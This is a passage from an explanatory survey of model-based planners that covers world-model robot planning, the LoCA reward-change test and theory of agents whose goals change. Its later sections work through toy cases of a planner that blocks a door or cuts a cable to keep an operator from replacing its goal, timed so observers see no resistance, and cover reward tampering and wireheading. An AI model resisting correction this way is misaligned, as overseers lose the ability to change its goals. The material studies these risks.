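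The search causes this problem, but the easiest fix is to change the reward. Adding a term for the distance between the hand and the handle lets the planner improve its plan gradually. A translated goal therefore has to be easy to search for as well as correct. Given the right reward, the planner succeeded almost every time on most tasks, but it was less consistent at standing on two legs and at placing a banana upright.

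People do part of V-JEPA 2-AC's search by supplying the intermediate pictures. Assran and colleagues explain that without these pictures, picking up and placing an object would require planning further ahead, which would make the search much larger and let prediction errors accumulate.

The world model can also be wrong about a single action. It has to infer from the camera image which direction each movement command refers to, which may be impossible if the robot's base is out of view. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked well. In one example, the correct action was to move the gripper 10 centimetres, but the model gave the lowest energy to a movement of about 5 centimetres. Replanning can correct this kind of error. If each action covered half the remaining distance, the gripper would be within a centimetre of its target after four actions.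 But replanning can't always make up for an error that causes the robot to drop the cup.

Comparing world models can also be misleading if the search differs. In one laboratory, the same planning method grasped the cup in 60 per cent of attempts with V-JEPA 2-AC and in none with Cosmos, a model that generates video. But the planner used only 80 samples per round with Cosmos, instead of 800, and still took four minutes per action. The worse result could come from the model, the smaller search or both.

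### LeCun's claim about objective-driven systems

Yann LeCun, a co-author of *V-JEPA 2*, argues that planning towards explicit objectives is also a way to make AI safe. In his slides *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) calls for systems that can reason and plan "yet are steerable and safe". In a later Paris talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said he wanted systems to be "controllable and safe by design", not by fine-tuning as with large language models. According to *Steering the future of AI*, Digital Watch's summary of another session, he said built-in guardrails would make such systems safe by construction, and compared this to making aeroplanes safe through careful engineering and regulation.

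LeCun, who now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, said in a lecture that choosing an action without being able to predict its consequences was "a very bad way" to do it and might be dangerous (reported by Brown University, 2026).

In its strongest form, the argument is that a planner should solve

$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_T} C(\hat s_1,\dots,\hat s_T;\, g) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G_j(\hat s_t) \le 0 \;\text{ for all } j \text{ and } t$$

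where $\hat s_t$ is a predicted state, $C$ is the cost of the plan under the goal $g$, and each $G_j$ is a guardrail. People can replace $g$ without retraining the system, and the same guardrails apply to every goal. Fine-tuning gives a language model a tendency to behave well, which an unusual prompt may overcome. In the planner, the guardrails are hard constraints, so no wording of the goal can remove them.

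V-JEPA 2-AC is good evidence that such systems are steerable, because the robot pursued goals that nobody had trained it for. It provides little evidence about safety, because its energy function has no guardrails. Its main limit is a cap of about 13 centimetres on each movement. The planner applies this cap when it draws samples, so the cap holds for every goal image. But the researchers added it because the model is less familiar with large movements, not to protect people or objects.

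### Wrong objectives and wrong predictions

One objection is that people can specify an objective or a guardrail wrongly. A goal image can include unwanted details, such as the old position of a bowl that somebody moved after taking the photograph. It can also leave out things that matter. If the robot knocks over a vase outside the camera's view, the energy doesn't change.

Guardrails have similar problems. In the robot-hand tasks of Yu and colleagues, GPT-4 could refer only to items on a fixed list, such as the apple, the bowl and the drawer handle. A person's hand was not on the list, so no reward program could make the robot keep away from one. In V-JEPA 2-AC, a guardrail would have to recognise a hand from 360,448 numbers. This would probably require another trained network, which could make mistakes. Part of the guardrail would then be a learned tendency, as with fine-tuning, so the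 contrast between the two is less sharp than LeCun suggests.

LeCun's side can reply that people can correct a wrong objective, as they did with the moonwalk. But this works only if someone notices the mistake before it causes lasting harm.

The other objection is that a planner can exploit errors in its model. It picks the plan with the best predicted result, so it tends to choose plans whose results the model overestimates. Yu and colleagues saw a version of this when MuJoCo MPC found fast, skilful movements in simulation that real robots could not perform. They added penalties to keep the movements slow and steady. The reward program switches these penalties on, so a new program that omitted them would presumably allow the fast movements again. LeCun's design avoids this by keeping the guardrails separate from the goal.

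Even separate guardrails check only the model's predictions. Suppose a planner considers 8,000 candidate plans per action, as many as V-JEPA 2-AC samples in its ten rounds. Suppose also that half of them take an unsafe shortcut, and that the model fails to predict the danger in one unsafe plan out of 1,000. On average, four unsafe plans will pass the check each time. If the shortcut scores better than the safe plans, the planner will choose one of those four. A larger search makes this more likely, because the planner has more chances to find a plan that the model gets wrong.

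A new goal can increase the risk by leading the robot into situations that were rare in its training data. V-JEPA 2-AC, for example, learned the effects of actions from four-second clips of an arm at a table. An unchanged guardrail that has worked for months with one goal may therefore fail with the next. The guarantees for predictive controllers depend on a known limit to the model's error, and no comparable limit is available for a world model learned from video, so LeCun's argument for steerability is much stronger than his argument for safety.

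Neither of these robots has a reason to resist a new goal, because neither planner predicts what its operator will do. But LeCun wants systems that plan further ahead and learn from video, which also shows how people behave. If such a system could predict that someone was about to replace its goal, its guardrails would also have to stop it from interfering.

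## Learning agents that must discover a changed reward for themselves

In every goal change described so far, an operator gave the planner its new goal. Many learning agents can't be given a goal this way. They learn from experience how the world responds to their actions and which outcomes bring reward, and plan with the resulting model. When the reward changes, such an agent has to discover the change from the rewards it receives, then work out what it means for places it hasn't visited since the change.

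### The Local Change Adaptation test

*The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test to measure this ability. An agent moves through an environment with two end states, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. The agent gets a reward only when it reaches one of them, which also ends the run. Training has three phases.

| Phase | Reward at T1 | Reward at T2 | Where training runs start |
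|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | anywhere |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | only near T1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | anywhere |

A one-way boundary surrounds T1, and an agent inside it can't leave before the run ends. In phase 2, every training run starts inside this boundary, so the agent finds out that the reward at T1 is now 1 but doesn't observe the rest of the environment.

Only one reward changes, but the best behaviour reverses almost everywhere. One version of the test uses a grid of 25 by 4 squares and a discount factor of 0.97. A reward of 4 is then worth more than a reward of 2 unless it is at least 23 steps further away, so in phase 1 the agent should head for T1 from nearly every square. Once T1 gives a reward of only 1, the agent should, by the same calculation, head for T2 from nearly every square outside the boundary. It learned in phase 1 how to reach T2 and what reward T2 gives, so it has all the information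 it needs, and a good planner should head for T2 from the start of phase 3.

The design follows experiments that distinguish planning from habit in animals and people. In a reward-revaluation test, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then make the food unpleasant while the lever is out of reach. If the rat presses less as soon as the lever returns, it has combined two things it learned separately: what the lever produces and what the food is now worth. Phase 2 of LoCA corresponds to making the food unpleasant, and the start of phase 3 corresponds to returning the lever. Van Seijen and colleagues point out that very different internal processes can produce similar behaviour, so an agent that passes doesn't necessarily plan the way a rat or a person does.

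Edward Tolman's older experiment with rats is a related but less strict test. As *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) recounts, the rats first explored a maze without food. Once food appeared, they quickly came close to the performance of rats that had found food there from the start. But Tolman's rats could keep running the maze with the food in place, whereas a LoCA agent has to choose correctly from places it has not visited since the rewards changed.

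The original test measures failure by the LoCA regret,

$$\sum_i (1 - f_i)\,\Delta$$

where $f_i$ is the share of test runs in which the agent reaches T2 in time at the $i$-th evaluation of phase 3, and $\Delta$ is the number of training steps between evaluations. An agent that failed every test run for 5,000 training steps and passed every one after that would have a regret of 5,000.

On the grid, a planner that learned a model and fully recalculated its values at each step had a regret of 0. Sarsa(λ), an algorithm that learns values directly from experience, had a regret of about 14,900. When the researchers made the planner learn ten times more slowly, it took far longer to learn the task from scratch, but its regret remained 0. LoCA therefore measures how well an agent uses what it has learned, separately from how fast it learns.

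### MuZero on Mountain Car

MuZero, the successor to AlphaZero, learns its own simulation model and searches it with MCTS. Van Seijen and colleagues tested it on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. T1 was the top of the hill, and T2 was the bottom of the valley at a speed close to zero. The agents trained for 200,000 steps in phase 1, 5,000 in phase 2 and 40,000 in phase 3.

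With its best settings, MuZero had a LoCA regret of 2,240, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ). With the other settings in the published comparison, its regret ranged from 2,460 to 6,120. Using 100 search simulations per step instead of 50 made little difference. PlaNet, another agent with a learned model, couldn't solve Mountain Car, so the researchers couldn't measure its regret.

MuZero's lower regret may just mean that it relearned faster, not that it came close to ideal adaptation. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that once regret is above zero, its size is little evidence of how close an agent is to ideal adaptation. In phase 3 the agent can visit the whole environment again, and most learning algorithms can then recover, with or without a model.

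Wan and colleagues therefore changed the scoring. They pause learning at intervals in every phase, start test runs from points across the environment, and compare the agent's average reward with the best possible. An agent counts as adaptive if it gets close to the best possible reward in both phase 1 and phase 2, while its training runs still start next to T1.

### Three planners that look alike until the reward changes

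With this scoring, Wan and colleagues compared three simple planners on the grid, where a quarter of all moves now went in a random direction. Each planner keeps a table with a value for every square and recalculates one of these values per step. With a model that predicts one step ahead, the calculation is

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \Big( \hat r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big)$$

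where $\hat r$ is the learned reward and $\hat p$ is the learned probability of each next square. The planners differ only in how far ahead the model predicts and which square they update.

| Planner | What the model predicts | Square it updates | Adapted in phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mb-1-r | the next square | a random one | yes |
| mb-1-c | the next square | the current one | no |
| mb-2-r | the square two steps later | a random one | no |

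All three did about equally well in phase 1, so a test with a constant goal would not have shown a difference between them. In phase 2, mb-1-c and mb-2-r did even worse than Sarsa(λ), which has no model. Sarsa(λ) kept going to T1 and collected the reward of 1, while the two planners mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing.

This can happen to mb-1-c in a corridor. Suppose the boundary is three steps from T1. In phase 2 the planner visits only the squares inside it, and the value of the outermost one falls from 3.76 to 0.94. The squares outside keep their old values of 3.65 at four steps from T1, 3.54 at five steps and 3.43 at six. At the four-step square, the agent backs away to the five-step square because its value is now higher than that of the square across the boundary. It then returns to the four-step square, which has the highest value nearby. Learning is paused for the test,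 so the agent moves back and forth between these two squares until the run ends. If learning continued, each update would lower their values by only about 6 per cent.

By contrast, mb-1-r also recalculates the values of squares that the agent isn't visiting, so the fall in value at T1 spreads from square to square until the route to T2 has the higher value.

The problem with mb-2-r is its model, which predicts where the agent will be two steps after an action. To do this, the model must assume what the second step will be, and it learned from data in which the agent was usually heading for T1. If T1 is on the left, for example, then after stepping right in phase 1 the agent usually stepped left again. The model therefore predicts that a step to the right will leave the agent back where it started after two steps. According to the model, hardly any action brings the agent closer to T2. Phase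 2 doesn't correct these predictions, because the agent never visits the squares they apply to.

The earlier study by van Seijen and colleagues shows how much harm this can do.

| Model predicts | Regret when learning from scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step ahead | 42,980 | 1,680 |
| 2 steps ahead | 40,250 | 24,870 |
| 5 steps ahead | 34,510 | 34,770 |

The five-step model learned fastest from scratch but adapted worst. Its training in phases 1 and 2 gave it no advantage when it had to head for T2. A developer who chose a planner by how fast it learned a single task would have chosen this one.

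The two groups explain MuZero's result differently. Van Seijen and colleagues suspect that parts of MuZero depend on the old policy, as the multi-step models do. Wan and colleagues think the way MuZero updates its values is partly responsible. MuZero trains its value estimate for a past state towards

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma^{i-1} r_{t+i} + \gamma^n v^{\text{target}}_{t+n}$$

where the $r$ are the rewards it recorded and $v^{\text{target}}$ is the value its search calculated when it actually reached the state $n$ steps later. In phase 2 MuZero still trains on runs through the middle of the environment, but with the numbers it stored in phase 1, so its values there stay high. This matters a great deal on Mountain Car, where an end state is typically 80 to 120 steps away and the search relies on learned values for everything beyond its own horizon. Both explanations are plausible, but neither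 group tested a MuZero with the suspected part removed.

### Old data and forgetting in PlaNet and DreamerV2

PlaNet avoids both problems because it has no value estimate and its model predicts one step at a time for whatever actions the planner chooses. It plans online by refining random action sequences, as V-JEPA 2-AC does. DreamerV2 instead uses a similar learned model to train a policy on simulated runs, and the policy then chooses actions without further simulation.

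Wan and colleagues tested both on a version of Reacher, in which the agent moves a two-jointed arm and observes only 64-by-64-pixel images. T1 and T2 were targets in opposite corners, and each run lasted 1,000 steps. The agent earned a target's reward for every step the arm's tip spent there.

Both agents keep past experience in a replay buffer and train their models on random samples from it. In one version of the test the buffer kept everything, while in the other the researchers emptied it at each phase change and refilled it with 50 runs of random movements. Refilling the buffer informed the agent that something had changed, which LoCA tests normally don't do.

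Neither agent adapted in phase 2 in either version. With the full buffer, they also did poorly in phase 3, when they could reach both targets again. DreamerV2 still went to the wrong target after much longer training.

The agents failed because they predicted too high a reward for T1. With a full buffer, the old rewards of 4 remained in the training data for T1. In a later experiment, reported in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) found that DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 2.5 for T1 at the end of phase 2. T1 therefore still looked better than T2, which gives a reward of 2. If the model predicts the average of the stored rewards, more than two thirds of the data for T1 must be new before its prediction falls below 2.

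With an emptied buffer, DreamerV2 correctly predicted a reward of 1 at T1 but got the rest of the environment wrong. A neural network uses many of the same weights for different situations, so training it only on data from around T1 also changed its predictions for T2, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. For agents with neural models, keeping old data therefore preserves the outdated reward, while deleting that data erases knowledge that is still correct.

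A medium-sized buffer doesn't solve this reliably. On a small grid with picture input, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tried buffers of several sizes with Dyna, a method that improves its values by simulating steps from remembered states. With the two largest buffers, the agent came close to the best possible reward early in phase 2, when it had enough new data about T1 and still enough old data about T2. Its performance then declined as data from around T1 came to dominate the buffer, so stopping the experiment at the early peak would have made the agent look adaptive.

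One comparison supports the view that the neural network is the main obstacle. Wan and colleagues built a version of Dyna with a linear model in which each weight affects only a small group of similar states. It adapted on Mountain Car even when half of all actions had random effects. A neural version failed even with the best settings they could find and actions that always worked as intended. However, the linear version needed a large store of remembered states to plan from. When the store was small, states near T1 soon filled it, and the planner updated values only there, much as mb-1-c did.

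### Forgetting only near the new data

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues addressed the dilemma by changing which data the agent deletes. An ordinary replay buffer deletes its oldest sample when it is full. Theirs deletes the oldest of the stored samples close to the new one if there are too many of them. The agent doesn't have to be told that the reward has changed. Once it finds that T1 gives a reward of 1, it soon replaces the old samples from T1, while those from T2 stay because the agent isn't adding any new ones there.

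The agent has to judge which states are close to each other, which is hard with images. At the start of training, it moves at random and trains a network to give similar codes to states that are one action apart. Two states then count as neighbours if the distance between their codes is below a fixed threshold.

With this buffer, the neural version of Dyna adapted on both Mountain Car and the small grid. On Mountain Car, it stored about 30,000 samples instead of 4.5 million. PlaNet and DreamerV2 train on sequences of steps, so the researchers kept the old sequences and deleted only their outdated rewards. Both agents then came close to the best possible reward in phase 2 of the Reacher task, and DreamerV2 correctly predicted a reward of about 1 at T1.

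These results show that deep learning can avoid the original failures, but the test problems were easy in important ways. Random movement was enough to explore them, and the Reacher arm needed only about 25 actions on average to reach a target. The tests also changed only the reward. If a door closed, two neighbouring states could become far apart, and the agent would have to relearn its distances as well.

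### Separate models for separate places

Replacing old samples one at a time can be slow. In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) divide the environment into regions with different rewards and give each region its own model and data. In their experiments, the agent consistently found three regions: T1, T2 and everything else.

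A classifier checks each new reward. When it finds an unexpected one at T1, the agent deletes its stored data for T1 and retrains only the model for that region. The models for T2 and the rest of the environment don't change, so the agent can't forget them.

This worked with Dyna, PlaNet and Dreamer, and all three recovered much faster than with local forgetting. Keeping three complete models took about three times as much memory and computing time as an ordinary agent. A version with one shared model and a separate reward predictor for each region took about as much as the ordinary agent. Alver and colleagues report similar results when they added noise to the rewards, and when the area around T1 became slippery at the same time as its reward changed.

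The method depends on detecting the change, which is fairly easy in LoCA because the agent has never received a reward of 1 before. The researchers trained the classifier on artificial examples with unfamiliar rewards. If T1's reward had dropped from 4 to 2, which the agent had already received at T2, the classifier might have missed the change. Dividing the environment by reward is also better suited to a test with two rewarding locations than to a task in which rewards vary gradually.

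The method also has a safety problem, because after detecting a change, the agent moves at random for a while to collect data for new regions and a new classifier. This does no harm in a simulated car, but a robot carrying a casualty should not respond to a new goal by moving at random. The researchers did not test whether the method works without this step.

### DreamerV3 and agents that never restart

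In an October 2026 review, Meinert and colleagues place LoCA within continual reinforcement learning, the study of agents that keep learning for as long as they operate. They propose ten desirable properties for such agents and acknowledge that the list reflects their own opinions. Five of the nine authors work at FractalBrain, a company in London. Meinert and colleagues know of no published evaluation in which one agent showed all ten properties.

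They see LoCA as a useful but narrow test of one of these properties, the ability to correct outdated predictions while keeping those that still hold. One reason is that LoCA repeatedly restarts the agent from a fresh position, so a mistake in one run doesn't affect the next. A working robot usually has to continue from wherever it ended up while pursuing its old goal.

The review also covers DreamerV2's successor, DreamerV3, which learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings but in separate training runs. When it had to learn several Atari games one after another, it forgot much of what it had learned about the earlier ones. ARROW, which selects the contents of its replay buffer to reflect the full range of past experience, forgot less with the same amount of memory. This is only indirect evidence about goal changes, because the Atari agent should ideally forget nothing, whereas a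 LoCA agent has to discard the old reward at T1. But it suggests that a newer and more capable agent can still suffer from catastrophic forgetting.

Meinert and colleagues describe PT-DQN, an agent that learned in a single run without restarts while the rewards in its world changed on a hidden schedule. It adds together two value estimates, a slow one for what stays the same and a fast one for current conditions. The fast estimate fades so that old rewards don't affect it for long. However, PT-DQN doesn't plan with a model, so it has to experience the new rewards along its route before its values there change. LoCA tests whether an agent can adapt without that experience.

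### What remains when the change is told

In LoCA, the agent doesn't have to search for the changed reward, because the experimenters place the agent right where the change occurred. Without that placement, if the reward at T2 had instead risen from 2 to 8, an agent that always goes to T1 might never find out. And if T1 had become dangerous, the agent would have to go there to discover it, probably many times. An operator who gives the planner the new reward function avoids both problems, and also part of the difficulty that made the agents fail these tests.

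| Cause of failure | With the new reward function supplied |
|---|---|
| Values updated only where the agent is | remains |
| Model that assumes the old policy | remains |
| Old rewards in the replay buffer | disappears if the program rescores the stored data |
| Forgetting in a neural model | no longer affects rewards, but can still affect predicted movements |

The results for mb-1-c and mb-2-r make the first two rows fairly certain. Both planners had thousands of steps in phase 2 to learn that T1 gave a reward of 1, and they already had the correct reward for T2, so giving them the new reward function would have added no information. They lacked a way to carry this information to the other squares, or a model that could represent the route to T2. Both would need the remedies for outdated values described earlier, and mb-2-r would also need a different model.

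PlaNet would probably benefit most from being given the new reward function. Its failures on the Reacher task came from wrong reward predictions, and it planned 50 steps ahead, twice the average distance to a target. With a correct reward function and an accurate model of the arm, it should be able to switch to T2 at its next decision. However, the operator would have to supply a function that works with PlaNet's learned codes for images, which is harder than entering two new numbers. On a task like Mountain Car, where both end states may lie beyond its planning horizon, the planner would again need value estimates and a way to update them everywhere.

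Supplying the reward function doesn't keep the rest of the model accurate either. Suppose a robot works at one end of a building for months and keeps training its neural model on what it sees there. Its predictions for the staircase at the other end may get worse without anyone noticing, because its old goal never takes it there. If the operator then sends it to that end, the robot will have the right goal but may plan its route with a model that no longer predicts falls on the stairs.

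## A planner that can foresee the change of its goal

The rescue robot had no reason to resist its new goal, because its simulations did not include the change. A planner that predicts the change may act to prevent it, depending on which goal it uses to score the later steps of a simulated future and which goal it assumes will guide its later actions.

### A robot, a door and a console

Suppose a robot sorts parcels and earns 1 point per step for 20 steps. After step 5, an operator will walk through a door to a console and replace the robot's goal. From then on the robot will do other work, which earns no points under the old goal. The robot can block the door, which takes one step, and then keep sorting until the end.

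A planner that doesn't simulate the change predicts 20 points if it leaves the door open and 19 if it blocks it, so it leaves the door open. A planner that simulates the change and scores every step by its present goal predicts 5 points with the door open and 19 with it blocked, so it blocks the door. Both planners have the same reward function, and the one that blocks the door predicts more accurately.

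A third kind of planner also simulates the change, but scores each step by the goal in force at that step. If the new goal gives 1 point per step, leaving the door open earns 5 + 15 = 20 points, and the planner leaves it open. If the new goal gives 3 points per step, leaving the door open earns 5 + 45 = 50. The planner then has a reason to hasten the change, because it would earn 57 if it could fetch the operator in its first step and work for the new goal from step 2.

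This planner blocks the door whenever doing so would earn it more points than allowing the goal change. It therefore also blocks the door if the new goal is worth less than 14/15 of a point per step. Suppose instead that the planner already has a new goal worth 3 points per step, and the operator means to restore the old one after five more steps. Allowing this is worth 5 × 3 + 10 × 1 = 25 points, while blocking the door is worth 14 × 3 = 42. Designers often choose the scale of a reward function for convenience, and here that choice would determine whether the operator can get in.

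We now add a shortcut that runs through the console's cable. Taking the shortcut earns one extra point and cuts the cable before the operator arrives, so the console no longer works.

| How the planner scores the future | Door open | Door blocked | Shortcut | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not simulate the change | 20 | 19 | 21 | shortcut |
| Simulates it, scores by the present goal | 5 | 19 | 21 | shortcut |
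| Simulates it, scores by the goal in force (new goal pays 1) | 20 | 19 | 21 | shortcut |
| Simulates it, scores by the goal in force (new goal pays 3) | 50 | 19 | 21 | door open |

The planner that doesn't simulate the change disables the console without aiming to. It has no incentive to resist the operator, but it still fails the test of acceptance because it destroys the means of changing its goal.

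An operator who found the cable cut could not tell which of the first two planners had done it. Rerouting the cable so that cutting it takes a step and earns nothing extra would help tell them apart. The planner that ignores the change then predicts a return of 19 if it cuts the cable and 20 if it doesn't, so it leaves the cable alone. The planner that simulates the change and keeps to its present goal predicts 19 if it prevents the change and 5 if it doesn't, so it still cuts the cable or blocks the door.

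The planner has reason to block the door even when the operator is unlikely to come. If the operator comes with probability $p$, leaving the door open is worth $20 - 15p$ under the old goal. Blocking it is worth 19, which is better whenever $p$ is above 1/15, or about 7 per cent.

Discounting mostly affects the timing. With a discount factor below 1, a lost step costs less the later it comes, so the planner does best to block the door in step 5, just before the operator arrives. It then compares 1 point now with

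$$\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{15}$$

which is larger for any $\gamma$ slightly above 0.5. A short horizon also delays the blocking. A planner that looks only three steps ahead gains nothing by blocking the door until step 5, when it can earn 2 points instead of 1. In both cases, someone who watched the robot for four steps would see no sign of resistance.

### Omohundro's argument for goal preservation

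The planner that blocks the door illustrates a general argument. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their goals from modification. He called this a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagined an agent that loves books and acquires the goal of burning them. The agent's whole future is then worse than useless by the standard of its original goal. An agent that can predict such a change has a reason to prevent it, whatever its goal is.

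Omohundro allowed three exceptions. An agent's goal might be to stop having that goal. The agent might delete a part of its goal that takes up a lot of memory and that it expects never to use. Or it might add a desire for revenge to its goals and reveal this to others to deter them from attacking.

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a related exception. A machine that maximises the number of paperclips receives an order to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems, and it rewrites its goal because obeying will lead to more paperclips than refusing. The robot could face a similar choice. If blocking the door made the operator cut the power after step 3, the robot would earn only 2 points by blocking it and 5 by letting the operator in. But a robot that could also protect its power supply might do that instead.

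The incentive also depends on how different the goals are. If the robot's work under the new goal still earned $y$ points per step under the old goal's scoring, leaving the door open would be worth $5 + 15y$ points, and the planner would do so if $y$ were above 14/15. Similarly, in the toy simulations in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), an agent avoided creating a successor with a different reward function only when the difference would have changed the successor's actions.

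Philosophers have questioned the argument in two ways. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines the version for self-preservation, which starts from the claim that staying in operation helps an agent achieve a wide range of goals. An agent may have many goals at once, so the claim has to hold for sets of goals and not just for each goal separately. An extra goal can also change what the robot does in the console example. If the robot also lost 15 points for obstructing a door, blocking it would be worth 4 points and leaving it open 5, so the robot would leave the door open, though it would still cut the cable.

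*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so at no moment is it irrationally failing to do what its goal requires. This seems a fair objection to the claim that every rational agent must guard its goals. But an operator still has reason to worry, because preserving a goal can be rational, and a planner that scores futures by its present goal will do whatever scores highest. At step 1 the planner still has the old goal and can reach the door, so it chooses the future that scores 19 over the one that scores 5.

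Omohundro's argument also requires the agent to predict that an action will serve its goal. Blocking the door would equally serve the old goal of the planner that doesn't simulate the change, but that planner leaves the door open because it doesn't predict the benefit.

### Three value functions

The three ways of scoring the future match three definitions in a mathematical treatment of Omohundro's argument. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied agents that can change their own utility function, which plays the part of the reward function here. At each step, the agent chooses an action in the world and also the utility function it will have next. The value of a choice at time $t$ is one of the following:

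$$Q^{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

$$Q^{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{actual}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]$$

$h_k$ is everything that has happened in the world up to step $k$, $u_t$ is the agent's present utility function, and $u_{k+1}$ is the one it will have after step $k$. "Same" means the agent predicts the future as though its present policy will choose all later actions. "Actual" means it predicts each later action from the policy it will have by then.

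The planner that leaves the door open because it doesn't simulate the change is ignorant, and the one that blocks the door is realistic. The planner that scores by the goal in force is hedonistic, but it differs slightly from the hedonistic agent in the formula above, which applies future goals without predicting how they will change its behaviour. The console planner predicts both the change of goal and the resulting change in behaviour. Everitt and colleagues note that their result for hedonistic agents also holds for this variant.

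They show that a hedonistic agent does best to give itself a utility function that always returns 1. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so no future can be worth more than $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, and the constant function reaches this maximum whatever happens in the world. In their example, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface that lets it set its utility to 1 permanently by entering a command instead of a move. After that, it has no reason to play chess well, though it may have a reason to stop anyone from restoring the old function.

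An ignorant agent assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in how they modify the agent. It may change its goal or damage its circuits by accident, because the damage doesn't affect its forecast. The robot that cuts the cable makes the same kind of mistake.

A realistic agent makes only harmless modifications. If its first policy is optimal by the realistic formula, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the *original* utility function. To prove this one step at a time, suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a new policy that would act badly after some possible observation. Every observation has a probability above zero, so the bad action gives adopting that policy a lower expected value than keeping the original one, and the agent doesn't adopt it. The result covers only situations the agent can reach by its own choices, so a policy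 it has adopted might still act badly in others.

The theorem assumes that the agent can make any change to itself at any time and correctly predicts the consequences. It also assumes that neither the agent's utility nor its predictions about the world depend on which changes it makes, and that no one else changes its goal.

Because of this last assumption, the theorem shows only that a realistic robot wouldn't walk to the console and replace its own goal with a worse one. It doesn't show that the robot would accept a loss to keep an operator out, which follows instead from comparing 5 with 19. Everitt and colleagues do say that a realistic agent will resist designers who want to correct a wrong utility function, but they present this as a known problem, not a theorem.

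They still regard the realistic agent as the safe one, because they measure performance by the original utility function and assume that it captures what people want. If it does, the agent is right to protect its goal. But an operator usually replaces a goal because it does not capture what people want.

### Hibbard's earlier proposition

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved that an agent will not modify itself under certain conditions. His agent's policy $\pi$ takes the history so far and returns both an action and the policy to use next. The agent always selects the pair with the highest value:

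$$\pi^*(h) = \arg\max_{a,\,\pi} v(\pi, ha)$$

where $v(\pi, ha)$ is the expected discounted utility of taking action $a$ after history $h$ and then following $\pi$.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose switching to some other policy $\pi'$ were strictly better than keeping $\pi^*$. Then, after at least one observation, $\pi'$ would have to choose a better pair of action and next policy than $\pi^*$ does. But $\pi^*$ chooses the best pair by definition, so no such $\pi'$ exists.

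Hibbard assumes that the discount factor is constant, that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement, and that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program. A console that lets an operator replace the goal gives the environment write access, so his proposition doesn't cover the example either.

Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's result is weaker than it looks, because it shows only that *one* optimal policy never modifies itself, while theirs shows that *all* optimal policies of a realistic agent are harmless in this respect. Hibbard's result depends heavily on his rule that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement, which makes it keep its policy whenever there is a tie. The same rule would also stop an ignorant agent from modifying itself, because an agent that predicts nothing about the consequences sees a tie between all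 modifications.

### Agents that consider or ignore a correction

In a later paper, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) compare agents whose goal a user can change. The agents move around a small grid with rocks, diamonds and a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly gives 1 point for each rock in the goal area and deducts 1 for each diamond. If the agent walks over the user's square, the user corrects the function. Two other squares let the agent itself change the reward for rocks or for diamonds.

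A standard reinforcement learning agent maximises the rewards it will receive, whatever function produces them. In the grid, the best such agent is the hedonistic planner, which sets both rewards to 1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

The alternative is to score the whole simulated future by the current reward function. The sum that the agent maximises at time $k$ changes from

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \quad \text{to} \quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

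where $S_t$ is the state at time $t$ and $\Theta_t$ stands for the reward function in force at that time. An agent of this kind may undo its own work. It might move rocks into the goal area, have its reward function corrected, and then remove them to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways of handling this inconsistency. An agent can consider it, by predicting that its later actions will follow a later reward function. Or it can ignore it, by planning as though it will pursue its current reward function to the end.

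In the grid, the best considering agent avoids the user, leaves the other two squares alone and collects rocks. The best ignoring agent neither avoids the user nor changes the rewards itself. The user corrects this agent, which then collects diamonds as intended.

A considering agent therefore behaves like a realistic one, and an ignoring agent like an ignorant one. In the 2016 paper ignorance was a defect, but here Everitt and colleagues say the better choice depends on whether it matters more that the agent protects its reward function from accidents or that the user can change it. An ignoring agent can also have a model that includes the user's correction, because its designer can still make it plan as though the correction will not affect its later actions.

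The reasoning uses diagrams of cause and effect, in which an agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a causal path from one of the agent's actions to its reward. For the realistic robot with the console, such a path runs from the blocked door to the goal at step 6, then to the robot's later actions, and then to the points it earns under the old goal. The ignoring robot's forecast breaks this path because its simulated later actions do not depend on the later goal.

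For considering agents, the claim that they will only ever want to *preserve* their reward function needs three assumptions:

- The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other robots could read it and would help only a robot with certain goals, the agent might have a reason to change it.
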